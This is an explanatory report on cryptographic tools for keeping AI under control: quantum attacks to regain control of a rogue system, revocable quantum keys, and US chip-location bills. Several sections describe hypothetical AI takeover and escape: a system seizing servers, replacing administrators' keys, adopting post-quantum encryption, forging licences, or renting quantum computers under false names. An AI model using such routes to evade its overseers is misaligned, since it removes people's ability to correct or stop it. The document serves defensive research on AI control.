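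Symmetric keys also make control harder to share. Anyone who can check a licence with a symmetric key can also forge one, so the governments in a treaty would have to trust whoever kept the keys or give each country its own set of blocks on every chip. With signatures, every government could hold the public key and check licences without being able to issue them.

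## Breaking a system's encryption to regain control of it

Suppose an AI system has taken over the servers it runs on, replaced the administrators' keys with its own and encrypted its files and messages. An overseer trying to regain control then has no key to withhold and no way to log in. With a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, the overseer might be able to calculate the system's private keys from its public ones and use them to shut it down.

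Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for regaining control of a system by breaking its encryption, so most of what follows is reasoning from published results about the cryptography. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, come closest. They consider a case where an overseer has a quantum computer and an AI agent doesn't. They suggest using this advantage to check the agent's behaviour or to design a reward that it can't easily tamper with, but they don't suggest using it to break into the agent.

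Published emergency measures are cruder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds cyber weapons, tracing the system's hardware and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. *Quantum Event Horizon*, an opinion post on a European Commission website, suggests a quantum kill switch that would make a rogue quantum processor collapse into an ordinary state. This would not affect an AI system running on ordinary chips.

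If the system is confined to known data centres, people can cut the power without decrypting anything. But according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut down by unplugging just one. Decryption would matter most if some of those computers were out of the overseer's reach.

### Four conditions

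A break-in of this kind works only if all of these are true:

- The system relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm can break.
- The overseer has the public key, or recorded traffic that contains it.
- The calculation finishes before the system changes the key.
- The recovered key lets the overseer give the system orders, not just read its data.

The third condition depends on the type of key. The table uses three of the attack times estimated for a 256-bit elliptic curve and assumes the attack starts as soon as the key comes into use. The first three lifetimes are examples.

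| Key | Lifetime | 23-minute attack | 10-day attack | 264-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session key, short connection | 10 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Session key, connection open all day | 24 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Web server's identity key | 90 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| Firmware-signing key | 10 years | In time | In time | In time |

### A recovered session key

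When two computers connect using TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, each creates a temporary key pair and sends the other the public half. Both then calculate the same session key. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, explain that an attacker who can break this exchange can decrypt recordings of old connections. Forging a server's signature, by contrast, works only live and while the server's certificate is valid. (The lead author is Noel Grover, not Lov Grover, who devised the search algorithm.)

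An attack that finishes "too late" in the table can therefore still reveal what the system sent, but the overseer can no longer intervene in the connection. If the connection is still open when the attack finishes and the overseer controls a router on its path, the overseer could replace the system's messages with forged ones. Refreshing the session key during a long connection does not prevent this, because TLS 1.3 calculates each new key from the previous one.

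The overseer would also face more keys than it could break. A system that opens one connection a second creates 86,400 session keys a day. A quantum computer that takes 23 minutes per key could break about 63 of those, or 0.07%, so the overseer would have to guess which connections mattered. The overseer could more easily find out which computers the system connects to from the network addresses, which TLS does not hide.

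An overseer who can decrypt a system's traffic can also take control of the system if the traffic contains a password or access token that still works. Administrators often control servers through SSH, a protocol for remote logins, and an AI system might use it to manage its own copies. SSH sends the user's public key inside the encrypted connection, so the overseer would need one attack to decrypt a recorded login and reveal the public key, and a second to calculate the matching private key. If each attack took 23 minutes, the overseer could log in as the system after 46 minutes. However, OpenSSH, the most widely used version, has included a post-quantum method in its default key exchange since 2022, which would block the first attack.

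### A recovered signing key

An overseer who recovered the key that signs software updates could send an update that halts the system. The public key is easy to obtain, because every machine that checks updates has a copy. Grover and colleagues note that firmware-signing keys are long-lived and that some devices rely on the same trusted keys for more than a decade. That would give even a slow quantum computer time to break one.

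But the overseer may not need a quantum computer, because the company that publishes the software already has the private key and a government could order it to sign the update. Breaking the key would help only if the company had lost it, refused to cooperate or was in a hostile country.

Like any stop command, the forged update has to reach the machine. A system that controls its servers could turn off updates or replace the stored public key with its own. It could not replace a key wired into the chip, but a chip normally checks its firmware at start-up, so the update would normally need a restart, and someone who can restart a server by hand could leave it off instead. A forged update looks most promising against copies running on thousands of other people's computers that still update automatically. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a system that has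 spread this way as much harder to shut down than one in data centres, and says it may be impossible to shut down by technical means.

An authoriser who had lost every copy of a stop key could also use a quantum computer to recalculate it from the public key in the chips. The same method would recover a lost licence key, which could then be used to restart chips whose permission had run out. Relying on this as a backup would be unwise, because anyone else with such a computer could recover the same keys.

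### A recovered storage key

Servers usually encrypt their disks with a symmetric cipher such as AES, so the overseer would have to search for the key. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × 2<sup>*k*/2</sup> steps for a key of *k* bits. For AES-128, that is

0.785 × 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps.

At one microsecond per step, the search takes about 460,000 years. For AES-256, it takes about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> years, which is hundreds of trillions of times the age of the universe.

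A million quantum computers sharing the search for an AES-128 key would need 460 years, even if each step took only a microsecond. Real steps would take longer, because each one has to run the whole cipher inside the quantum computer, and a microsecond is only about long enough for one round of error correction in superconducting designs.

The overseer has a better chance if the system has encrypted the AES key with an RSA or elliptic-curve public key, as ransomware often does. The overseer could recover the AES key with Shor's algorithm, just as it could open an escrow package. Even a quantum computer that took 264 days would be fast enough, because the files will still be there.

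Decrypting a disk does not stop a copy of the system that is already running, because that copy has its data in memory. Decryption would be more useful after the system has been stopped, for example to recover hospital records that the system had encrypted or to study a seized copy of its weights.

### A system that chooses its own cryptography

An AI system that can lock out its administrators can probably also install free software for post-quantum encryption. It could use AES-256 for its files, ML-KEM (the NIST standard for post-quantum key exchange) for its connections and ML-DSA for its signatures. Grover and colleagues report no known break of any of these. Sevilla and Moreno pointed out in 2019 that an agent could hide its internal state with quantum-resistant cryptography.

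A system might use post-quantum encryption without having to choose it. The main web browsers now default to a hybrid key exchange that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. According to figures from the network company Cloudflare that Grover and colleagues cite, more than half of the web traffic that people send to it already has post-quantum encryption. A US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to switch their most important civilian systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Few vulnerable systems may be left by the time an overseer has a large enough quantum computer.

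The plan therefore works only if the AI system is capable enough to shut out its operators but fails to protect its communications against a well-known attack. A less capable system would probably leave the operators' own access working. Even if the system generally protects its communications, the overseer might be able to break the encryption on a machine the system took over without upgrading, or decrypt traffic recorded before the system changed its encryption.

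Post-quantum encryption could also prevent the recovery of AI systems that their developers encrypted on purpose. If custodians destroyed the key to a homomorphically encrypted model, as *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes, Shor's algorithm probably could not recover the model, because practical homomorphic schemes rely on lattice problems.

Sevilla and Moreno also suggest treating a system's use of encryption as a warning sign. If an agent has no reason to encrypt anything in its normal work, an attempt to do so might justify shutting it down. This would not require a quantum computer, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that uses the web, where nearly every connection is encrypted.

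### Breaking compared with escrow

An overseer who wants access in an emergency could arrange it in advance by having the operator deposit a key.

| | Escrowed key | Quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two hours under the US rules of the 1990s | 18–23 minutes per elliptic-curve key on the fastest design, days or months on others |
| Cost | Staff and secure storage for as long as the key is in use | A quantum computer far larger than any that exists |
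| Reliability | Works while the system uses the deposited key | Works while the system uses RSA or elliptic curves |
| Who can use it | Whoever holds the deposited key | Anyone with a large enough quantum computer |

A quantum attack would, by the best estimate, be faster than recovering the key under the old escrow rules, but escrow could be faster if the custodians were on call. Escrow is far cheaper for one system. A government that had already built a quantum computer for other purposes would pay little extra for each attack, though it would have to interrupt the computer's other work.

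Neither key escrow nor quantum decryption is reliable against a system that generates new keys. But designers can combine escrow with a lock the system cannot alter, and custodians can test the deposited key every month. An overseer could also rehearse a quantum attack, but the rehearsal would be worthless if the system then changed its cryptography.

Access is much harder to restrict with quantum decryption than with key escrow. A quantum computer can attack every system with the same weakness, and its owner needs nobody's agreement, whereas an escrowed key opens one system and its custodians can require a quorum before anyone uses it. Princeton University CITP judged in 2019 that the leading laboratory was probably only a few months ahead of the next, and that a working machine would be almost impossible to keep secret. A government that relied on being the only one able to break in might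 lose that advantage within a year. The estimate is old and was the researchers' own judgement, but several companies and countries are still pursuing the technology.

### Keeping systems breakable on purpose

A government could try to preserve its ability to break an AI system's encryption with a quantum computer by requiring AI developers to keep using elliptic-curve cryptography. Developers who complied would then be vulnerable to anyone else with a capable quantum computer. A rival state could steal encrypted models, forge updates and decrypt traffic it had recorded years earlier. An AI system that escaped could ignore the rule and switch to ML-KEM, which is designed to resist quantum attacks.

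In the 1990s, US export rules limited many RSA keys in software sold abroad to 512 bits. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers revealed that many web servers still accepted these keys, and that an attacker on the network could trick some browsers into using one, an attack known as FREAK. By then, anyone could factor a 512-bit number within hours on rented conventional computers.

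Deliberately weak cryptography would also help an AI system escape control. If its chip checked licences with an elliptic-curve signature, chosen so that the government could break in, the system could use the same attack to forge licences for itself.

### An AI system attacking its own locks

No AI system is publicly known to have broken a properly generated RSA-2048 key, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key or any of the post-quantum standards. An AI system would need access to a quantum computer to break the RSA or elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm, and it might rent one under a false name or reach one through a stolen account. A 264-day job on a scarce machine would be hard to hide from its operator, but a 23-minute job might pass as ordinary research.

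Yadavalli, Rajakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Quantum Computers against Untrusted Users*, take this possibility seriously and name misaligned AI agents among the users who might misuse public quantum computers. Checking each program for known attacks would not be enough, because a user could disguise an attack or spread it over many requests. They propose limiting what goes into the machine and what comes out:

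1. The user submits a program.
2. The server then picks a random starting value, 0 or 1, for every qubit.
3. It runs the program and measures a single qubit.
4. The user receives that one bit and the list of starting values.

Shor's algorithm normally needs the whole measurement. In the toy example, the attacker measured 614 and used 614/2,048 to find the period. The first bit alone would show only that the number was below 1,024. Yadavalli and colleagues prove that, for the quantum stage of the standard factoring methods, an ordinary computer could produce this one bit as well as a quantum computer.

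An attacker could try to make the quantum computer finish the calculation internally and return part of a factor as its one bit of output. This requires many qubits that start at a known value, and randomizing the starting values removes them. The researchers believe this blocks the attack but cannot prove it, and they say a proof would settle a major open problem in computer science. The restrictions would also rule out most quantum chemistry, one of the main reasons for building these machines. The server enforces the protection, so an AI system that took over the server could switch it off.

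The system would need new mathematics to break a post-quantum lock. The best known quantum attacks on lattice schemes take roughly 2<sup>0.265β</sup> operations, where β is the size of the blocks in which the attacker must process the lattice. Grover and colleagues put β at about 877 for the largest version of ML-KEM, which gives 2<sup>232</sup> operations, and at about 420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, which gives 2<sup>111</sup>. They then suppose that attackers can perform 2<sup>80</sup> operations in 2033 and 2<sup>92</sup> in 2036, an increase that would require computing capacity to double every three months. Even so, an attacker would need an undiscovered method that cut β by 66% to break ML-KEM in 2033, or by 17% to break ML-DSA in 2036.

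The paper also gives dates for such breaks, but these depend on an assumed arrival of human-level AI in 2028 and on values that the researchers chose rather than measured. All of the researchers have ties to EnQuanta, which sells quantum-resistant cryptography. The paper's arithmetic is more useful, because it shows that the smallest version of ML-DSA has much less room for error than ML-KEM. This strengthens the case for using hash-based signatures, or at least a larger version of ML-DSA, in a lock that nobody can replace.

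AI systems can already produce some new mathematics, and Grover and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. It is unknown whether a similar system could find a better attack on lattice-based encryption. Grover and colleagues think a software mistake or a hardware leak is more likely than a mathematical breakthrough to defeat post-quantum encryption before 2035. Exploiting such a mistake or leak doesn't require a quantum computer. Some AI models are already good at finding software flaws that people have missed for years, so a system trying to escape would probably start with the program that handles the keys.

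## Quantum decryption keys that can be revoked

Anyone who has held an ordinary key may have copied it, so returning the key doesn't show that they can no longer use it. The usual remedy is to change the key. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2024) gives an example of the drawback. Alice lends Bob her private decryption key for a while. To end the loan, she has to create a new key pair and tell everyone who writes to her to use the new public key. If Charlie misses the announcement and encrypts his next message with the old public key, Bob can still read it.

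If the key were a quantum state, Bob could not copy it. Alice could then ask for proof that he no longer had it, and Charlie could keep using the same public key.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, such as +, which is (0 + 1)/√2, or −, which is (0 − 1)/√2. A device can test whether a qubit is 0 or 1, or whether it is + or −. If it tests whether a + is 0 or 1, the result is random and the qubit stays in whichever state came up, so the + is lost.

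By the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copies 0 and 1, turning them into 00 and 11. Quantum devices act on each part of a combination separately, so this one would turn the state +, which is (0 + 1)/√2, into (00 + 11)/√2. Two copies of + would instead be (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2, so the device fails to copy +.

In the 1970s Stephen Wiesner used this principle to design banknotes that nobody could forge, a method he called conjugate coding. The bank gives each note a serial number and a row of qubits, sets each qubit at random to 0, 1, + or −, and records the states in a secret list. Suppose note 517 holds 0, +, 1 and −. To check it, the bank looks up the number, tests the first and third qubits for 0 or 1 and the other two for + or −, and gets the right answers without disturbing the qubits.

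A forger doesn't know which test to use. If he tests every qubit for 0 or 1 and makes two notes from the results, the first and third qubits will be right on both. The second and fourth will be random 0s and 1s, each with a 50% chance of passing the bank's test. Averaged over both types of qubit, the chance that both copies pass is

½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8.

Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012), in *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money*, found that the best possible method raises the forger's chance of success to three quarters per qubit. For a 100-qubit note, the chance is (3/4)<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

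That figure assumes the forger cannot keep testing the same note. *Quantum Technology for Economists* (2020) describes how a forger can work out a note's state by guessing one qubit at a time if the bank returns each note after checking it. A more elaborate version of the attack works even if the bank keeps the notes that fail, so one proposal is to issue a new quantum state after every successful check. A lender of quantum keys has a similar problem if a borrower can repeatedly try to return one.

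### A key that still decrypts

A banknote only has to pass a test, whereas a key has to decrypt many messages without wearing out. Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing*, start with two ordinary key pairs. The lender combines the two private keys, k₀ and k₁, in one quantum state:

(|0, k₀⟩ + |1, k₁⟩)/√2

The sender encrypts each message twice, once with each public key. The borrower's quantum computer decrypts with both private keys in combination. Both keys give the same message, so reading it does not reveal which key produced it, and the keys' quantum state stays intact for the next message.

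The borrower could cheat by measuring the state, which would give him an ordinary key, say k₀, that he could copy. If he then returned what was left, it would pass the lender's test half the time. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no practical attack on one pair does noticeably better, and they use many pairs together to make the chance of cheating successfully negligible.

### The five steps and the security game

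Secure key leasing, in the version that Kitagawa and colleagues defined in 2024, has five steps:

1. **Generate.** The lender creates a public encryption key *ek*, a quantum decryption key *dk* and a secret verification key *dvk*.
2. **Encrypt.** Anyone can use *ek* to turn a message *m* into a ciphertext *ct*.
3. **Decrypt.** The borrower uses *dk* to recover *m* from *ct*.
4. **Delete.** The borrower measures *dk* in a way that destroys it, and the results form a certificate *cert* made of ordinary bits.
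5. **Verify.** The lender uses *dvk* to accept or reject *cert*.

When the key controls a machine, the lender is the authoriser. The certificate is a string of bits, so the borrower could send it by email.

Cryptographers define security with a game between the lender and an attacker:

1. The lender gives the attacker *ek* and *dk*.
2. The attacker sends back a certificate and two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. If the certificate is invalid, the attacker loses.
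3. The lender chooses *b*, which is 0 or 1, encrypts *m*<sub>b</sub> and sends the attacker the result along with *dvk*.
4. The attacker outputs a guess *b*′.

The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic quantum computer,

|Pr[*b*′ = 1 and *cert* is valid, when *b* = 1] − Pr[*b*′ = 1 and *cert* is valid, when *b* = 0]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ sets the strength of the scheme, much as key length does, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. In words, an attacker who has produced a valid certificate can no longer tell which of the two messages was encrypted, and so cannot decrypt new messages.

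The definition's guarantee applies only if the borrower sends a valid certificate, and it doesn't cover messages that the borrower could have decrypted before sending it.

### What the certificate proves

Kitagawa and colleagues make such a certificate possible by hiding tests inside the key. The key has many positions, each with its own pair of private keys. The lender secretly picks about half of the positions, where the quantum state contains only one of the two keys. The rest are test positions, where the state combines both keys, with a plus or minus sign that only the lender knows.

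Suppose that at one test position k₀ is 01, k₁ is 11 and the sign is minus, so the state is (|0, 01⟩ − |1, 11⟩)/√2. To delete it, the borrower tests all three qubits for + or −, writing 0 for + and 1 for −. The results are random, except that the first two must add up to an odd number, because the keys differ only in their first bit and the sign is minus. The borrower might get 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, for example, but never 0, 0, 1. The lender knows both keys and the sign, so she can check the results. The borrower has learned nothing about either key and has destroyed the state that held them.

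A borrower who reads out a key instead learns nothing about the sign, so he has to guess a result that fits the rule. He has a 50% chance of passing at a test position and is safe at any other, so his average chance per position is three quarters, the same as for the best banknote forger. If he does this at 100 positions, his chance of going undetected is again about 3 in 10 trillion. Other ways of cheating may work better, but the security proof shows that the chance of success falls exponentially for all of them as the lender adds positions. Cheating at only a few positions doesn't help, because the key at each position decrypts a single bit of a random message and the borrower needs every bit.

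The verification key contains both private keys only for the test positions, so someone who steals it after the deletion still lacks the keys for the other positions. In the 2023 scheme of Agrawal and colleagues, the verification key contains every private key, so a leak would expose them all.

### Three similar ideas

Cryptographers use quantum states to control access in several other ways, which are easy to confuse with key leasing.

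| Method | What the holder has | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion | A quantum ciphertext | After proving deletion, the holder cannot read the message, even with the key |
| Secure software leasing | A quantum program | After returning the program, the holder cannot run it on the official platform |
| Secure key leasing | A quantum key | After proving deletion or return, the holder cannot do the key's job by any practical method |
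| Copy protection | A quantum program or key | The holder can never make a second working copy |

Certified deletion would suit a sender who wanted to take back a file before it was read. It protects one ciphertext, whereas key leasing protects everything that people later encrypt with the same public key. Secure software leasing protects only weakly against piracy, because someone who has returned a program might still be able to run a leftover copy using their own software.

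Copy protection is the strongest of the four. If a borrower could make two working keys, he could return one and keep the other, so a scheme that prevents copying also allows secure leasing. But the known copy-protection schemes for cryptographic keys need indistinguishability obfuscation, which the LessWrong kill-switch proposal also uses. Nobody knows how to build a quantum-resistant version of it from well-studied assumptions. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) also cites a proof that neither copy protection nor software leasing is possible for every program. Key leasing is a weaker requirement, and researchers have built it from ordinary assumptions.

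### Simpler equipment for the lender

Two groups independently introduced secure key leasing for public-key encryption in early 2023. Agrawal and colleagues needed only a public-key encryption scheme that resists quantum attack, but the borrower had to send the key back as a quantum state. In *Revocable Cryptography from Learning with Errors*, Ananth, Poremba and Vaikuntanathan (2023) let the borrower send an ordinary certificate of deletion instead. Their scheme relies on learning with errors, the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. They proved it secure only against borrowers whose deletion almost always passes the check, and relied on a conjecture for the rest. A follow-up paper removed the conjecture in 2024. The 2024 framework allowed an ordinary certificate and required no assumption beyond public-key encryption.

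In all three schemes the lender must prepare quantum states and send them to the borrower. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) lets the lender use an ordinary computer and an ordinary internet connection. Such schemes rely on functions in which pairs of inputs share an output. Suppose the inputs 2 and 5 both give 9. The borrower's quantum computer applies the function to a combination of all the inputs and measures the output. If it gets 9, it is left with a combination of 2 and 5. The lender can use secret information about the function to work out both numbers, but the borrower cannot. In one version, the lender then sends k₀ scrambled with the 2 and k₁ scrambled with the 5, and the borrower's computer unscrambles them into a combination of the two keys.

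The security of this scheme depends on the learning with errors problem being hard to solve. The scheme works for decryption keys, signing keys and the keys of pseudorandom functions, which produce random-looking output and are a building block of symmetric encryption. An earlier scheme also didn't require the lender to have a quantum computer, but it worked only for encryption. The borrower still needs a quantum computer, and a more capable one than before, because the computer has to calculate the paired function on a combination of inputs.

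In *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game*, Xu and Takeuchi (2025) reach a similar result through a puzzle. One player fills in a column of a three-by-three grid with 0s and 1s that must add up to an odd number, and another fills in a row that must add up to an even number. They win if they put the same number in the square where the column and row cross. No complete grid satisfies every rule, because its total would be odd when added by columns and even when added by rows. Players who cannot communicate therefore win at most eight times in nine on average, unless they share linked quantum states, which can let them always win. If they always win, the column player cannot be certain of the other player's whole row.

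The scheme uses encryption to make one quantum computer play both parts in a two-player game. Winning answers are evidence that the borrower has given up information needed to keep using the key. The scheme requires public-key encryption and a weaker assumption than learning with errors. But the proof covers only one round of the game, in which a cheating borrower's chance of success is below 1 but not negligible. Xu and Takeuchi have to assume that repeating the game many times in parallel makes this chance negligible. Their protocol also takes many exchanges of messages, while the learning-with-errors scheme takes only a few.

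### Many borrowers

The schemes above cover one leased key at a time. If a lender gave a thousand borrowers copies of the same quantum state, the borrowers could pool their copies, measure them in different ways and work out the state. The lender could instead give each borrower a separate key, but then every sender would have to encrypt each message a thousand times.

*PKE and ABE with Collusion-Resistant Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) protects against colluding borrowers under the learning-with-errors assumption. The lender can issue any number of different quantum keys for one public key with little increase in message size. Borrowers have to return their keys as quantum states. Another version uses ordinary certificates, but it depends on an advanced kind of encryption that nobody has built in the required form without indistinguishability obfuscation. In later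 work, the same researchers extended the protection against collusion to signing keys, and to pseudorandom functions if the lender sets a maximum number of borrowers in advance.

The guarantee applies only when every borrower returns their key. If 999 out of 1,000 borrowers return theirs and one refuses, that borrower can keep decrypting messages and pass them to the others.

Kitagawa and colleagues compare their scheme with broadcast encryption, an established method that uses ordinary keys and lets the sender choose who can read each message. Broadcast encryption needs a list of revoked users and an updated encryption key whenever new users are added, while leasing needs neither. For a shutdown, however, the list is an advantage because it lets the sender exclude a borrower who refuses to cooperate.

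### Noise

Most of these schemes assume perfect equipment. A lender who checked a certificate strictly would reject an honest borrower whose key had been slightly damaged in transit. In *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, Xu and Takeuchi (2026) describe what they call the first scheme that tolerates errors.

If the lender simply ignores a few wrong results, a borrower may be able to cheat. Suppose the sender protects a one-bit message against errors by repeating it at every position. The borrower could keep one position, delete the rest honestly and make up the missing result. If the lender allowed one mistake, the borrower would pass and could use the position he kept to decrypt every future message. Xu and Takeuchi avoid this by spreading a longer message over the positions with an error-correcting code, and calculate how many mistakes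 the lender can safely allow.

In the example, the lender can accept errors in about 2% of the test positions. Decryption tolerates fewer errors, because the code can repair only one error in each block of seven positions. If each position independently had a 2% chance of giving a wrong bit, a key with 100 blocks would have at least one block that the code couldn't repair about 55% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per position, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The scheme needs no assumption beyond public-key encryption, but the lender has to send the key over a quantum connection. Each leased key also works only for one-bit messages, so longer messages need proportionally longer keys.

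| Scheme | Hardness assumption | Lender's equipment | Proof of deletion or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme, 2023 | Public-key encryption | Quantum | Quantum state |
| First lattice scheme, 2023 | Learning with errors | Quantum | Ordinary bits |
| Hidden tests, 2024 | Public-key encryption | Quantum | Ordinary bits |
| Many borrowers, 2025 | Learning with errors | Quantum | Quantum state |
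| Magic square, 2025 | Paired functions, public-key encryption and a conjecture | Ordinary | Ordinary bits |
| Ordinary lender, 2025–26 | Learning with errors | Ordinary | Ordinary bits |
| Error-tolerant, 2026 | Public-key encryption | Quantum | Ordinary bits |

### Using a leased key to stop a system

A leased key could control access to an encrypted AI model, but revoking the key would not erase weights that the borrower had already decrypted. A company that had saved those weights could delete the key, send a valid certificate of deletion and keep running the model.

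A leased key is more useful for a continuing supply of information, such as an encrypted channel for software updates. Once the borrower had proved that it had deleted the key, it could not read later updates, and the developer could keep the same public key for everyone else. The system would keep running its old software, so revoking the key would stop the system only if it could not work for long without updates.

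Leased signing keys look more promising. A company could lend an AI agent a key for signing payments and revoke it when the job was finished, without telling every bank about a new public key. But the agent might have signed payments in advance. In their 2024 paper, Kitagawa and colleagues note that the lender cannot tell what the borrower has signed when signing leaves the key unchanged, as in their scheme. Each payment would need a date or a nonce from the bank so that the agent could not save it for later.

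Ananth and colleagues also made leased keys for homomorphic encryption, which would let custodians prove that they could no longer read the output of a model that runs in encrypted form. This only partly solves the problem of proving that every copy of a key is gone, because the lender who created the quantum key also has a master key made of ordinary bits, and nobody can prove that she has deleted it.

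Every use depends on the borrower's cooperation. Xu and Takeuchi acknowledge that a borrower can refuse to delete the key. The authoriser will notice that no certificate has arrived, but the borrower can still decrypt. An expiring licence is stronger because the chip stops whether or not its owner cooperates. An AI system that had taken over the borrower's computer would have no reason to send a certificate.

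The theft of a quantum key is easier to detect than the theft of an ordinary one. Ananth and colleagues point out that spies once took the keys protecting mobile-phone calls without anyone noticing. A thief who took a quantum key would leave its owner unable to decrypt, so the owner would soon discover the theft.

### Deposits and short leases

A deposit would give the borrower a reason to cooperate. Kitagawa and colleagues mention a service that refunds customers who return their keys within a trial period. Suppose continued access is worth $2 million to the borrower and the deposit is $5 million. With an ordinary key, the borrower could keep a copy, return the original and have both. With a quantum key, a borrower who keeps access has almost no chance of producing a valid certificate, so he gives up $5 million to gain $2 million. In general the deposit has to exceed the value of access:

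deposit × (1 − chance of cheating successfully) > value of continued access.

This should work on a company that cares about money and has not already saved what it wanted. It would have little effect on a state, or on an AI system that was not spending its own money. It also penalises honest borrowers whose keys fail in storage, because the authoriser can't distinguish a failed key from a refusal. If 1% of keys fail this way, an honest borrower loses $50,000 on average.

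Short leases limit the damage from a refusal. The authoriser could encrypt each week's updates with a new public key, and lease the next week's decryption key only after receiving a certificate for the last one. A borrower who refused could read the rest of that week's updates but nothing later. Most of the protection comes from changing the key, which works equally well with ordinary keys. Quantum keys also let the authoriser end access mid-week, if the borrower agrees. This would be more useful where changing the public key was slow or expensive, for example if a manufacturer had built it into millions of devices.

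### Storing the key

A borrower has to keep the quantum state intact for the whole lease. Physicists estimated in 2021 that a single trapped ion could hold a qubit for more than an hour, but a leased key needs many qubits. If k₀ and k₁ are each 256 bits long, one position takes 257 qubits, and damage to any of them can spoil the position. Even if every qubit lasted an hour, about 2% of the positions would fail within about a second. The error-tolerant scheme can handle small transmission faults, but a week's lease would also need quantum error correction.

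Google reported in 2024 that an error-corrected qubit on its Willow chip failed about 0.14% of the time in each cycle of roughly a microsecond. Keeping 98% of the positions intact for a week would require a failure rate about 10 trillion times lower. In principle, using enough physical qubits for each error-corrected qubit could achieve that rate.

The borrower also has to run the decryption program on the stored state, which takes a general-purpose quantum computer as well as a memory. Suppose the sender wants to transmit a 256-bit AES key, one bit at a time, with 128 positions for each bit. The leased key would then take up

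256 × 128 × 257 ≈ 8.4 million logical qubits.

Gidney's code-breaking design uses 430 physical qubits for each idle logical qubit. At that rate, this comes to about 3.6 billion physical qubits, roughly 4,000 times as many as the design needs to break RSA-2048. If cryptographers found a way to protect all 256 bits with the number of positions now needed for one bit, the total would fall to about 14 million. Xu and Takeuchi list shorter keys as an open problem. These are rough figures for one type of scheme, but both totals are far beyond any existing machine.

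Experiments have demonstrated Wiesner's banknotes, but nobody appears to have leased a working decryption key in one. In 2025 a group in Paris briefly stored the banknotes' quantum states in a cloud of cold atoms before checking them, whereas earlier demonstrations checked them immediately. Other physicists have tried the paired functions on a small trapped-ion computer, but Xu and Takeuchi think running them accurately enough for key leasing would be hard with current equipment. The theory has advanced quickly since 2023, but a company that wanted to revoke access today would have to use ordinary keys and change them often.

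## Who may hold the power to shut systems down

Whoever holds a stop key, quantum or ordinary, also needs legal authority to use it. Public debate about kill switches often treats three legal powers as one: finding out where a chip is, making a developer stop a model, and disabling hardware remotely. Only the power to disable hardware depends on a lock like the ones described so far, and the main US bills do not include that power.

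| Measure | Power | Key the authoriser must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Find out where exported chips are | None |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Find out where customers' chips are | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a developer to slow or stop a model | None |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Make developers build a switch that they control themselves | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a company's AI development | None |
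| Representative Foster's licence proposal | Disable chips that have no licence | A key that signs licences |

### Finding out where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version the same month. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

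The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, after a congressional report concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill also requires manufacturers to share credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. The bill gives nobody the power to switch off a chip, though the department might eventually recommend remote disabling as a result of its study.

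By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The Act will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

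Eastland describes the final version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the text offers that choice, an exporter might comply by keeping records of which customer has which chip. A dishonest customer could falsify those records more easily than a measurement of the chip's location.

Location can be measured by timing a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce.
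2. The chip signs the nonce with its own private key, as it does for attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

distance in km ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds, or 25 milliseconds if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

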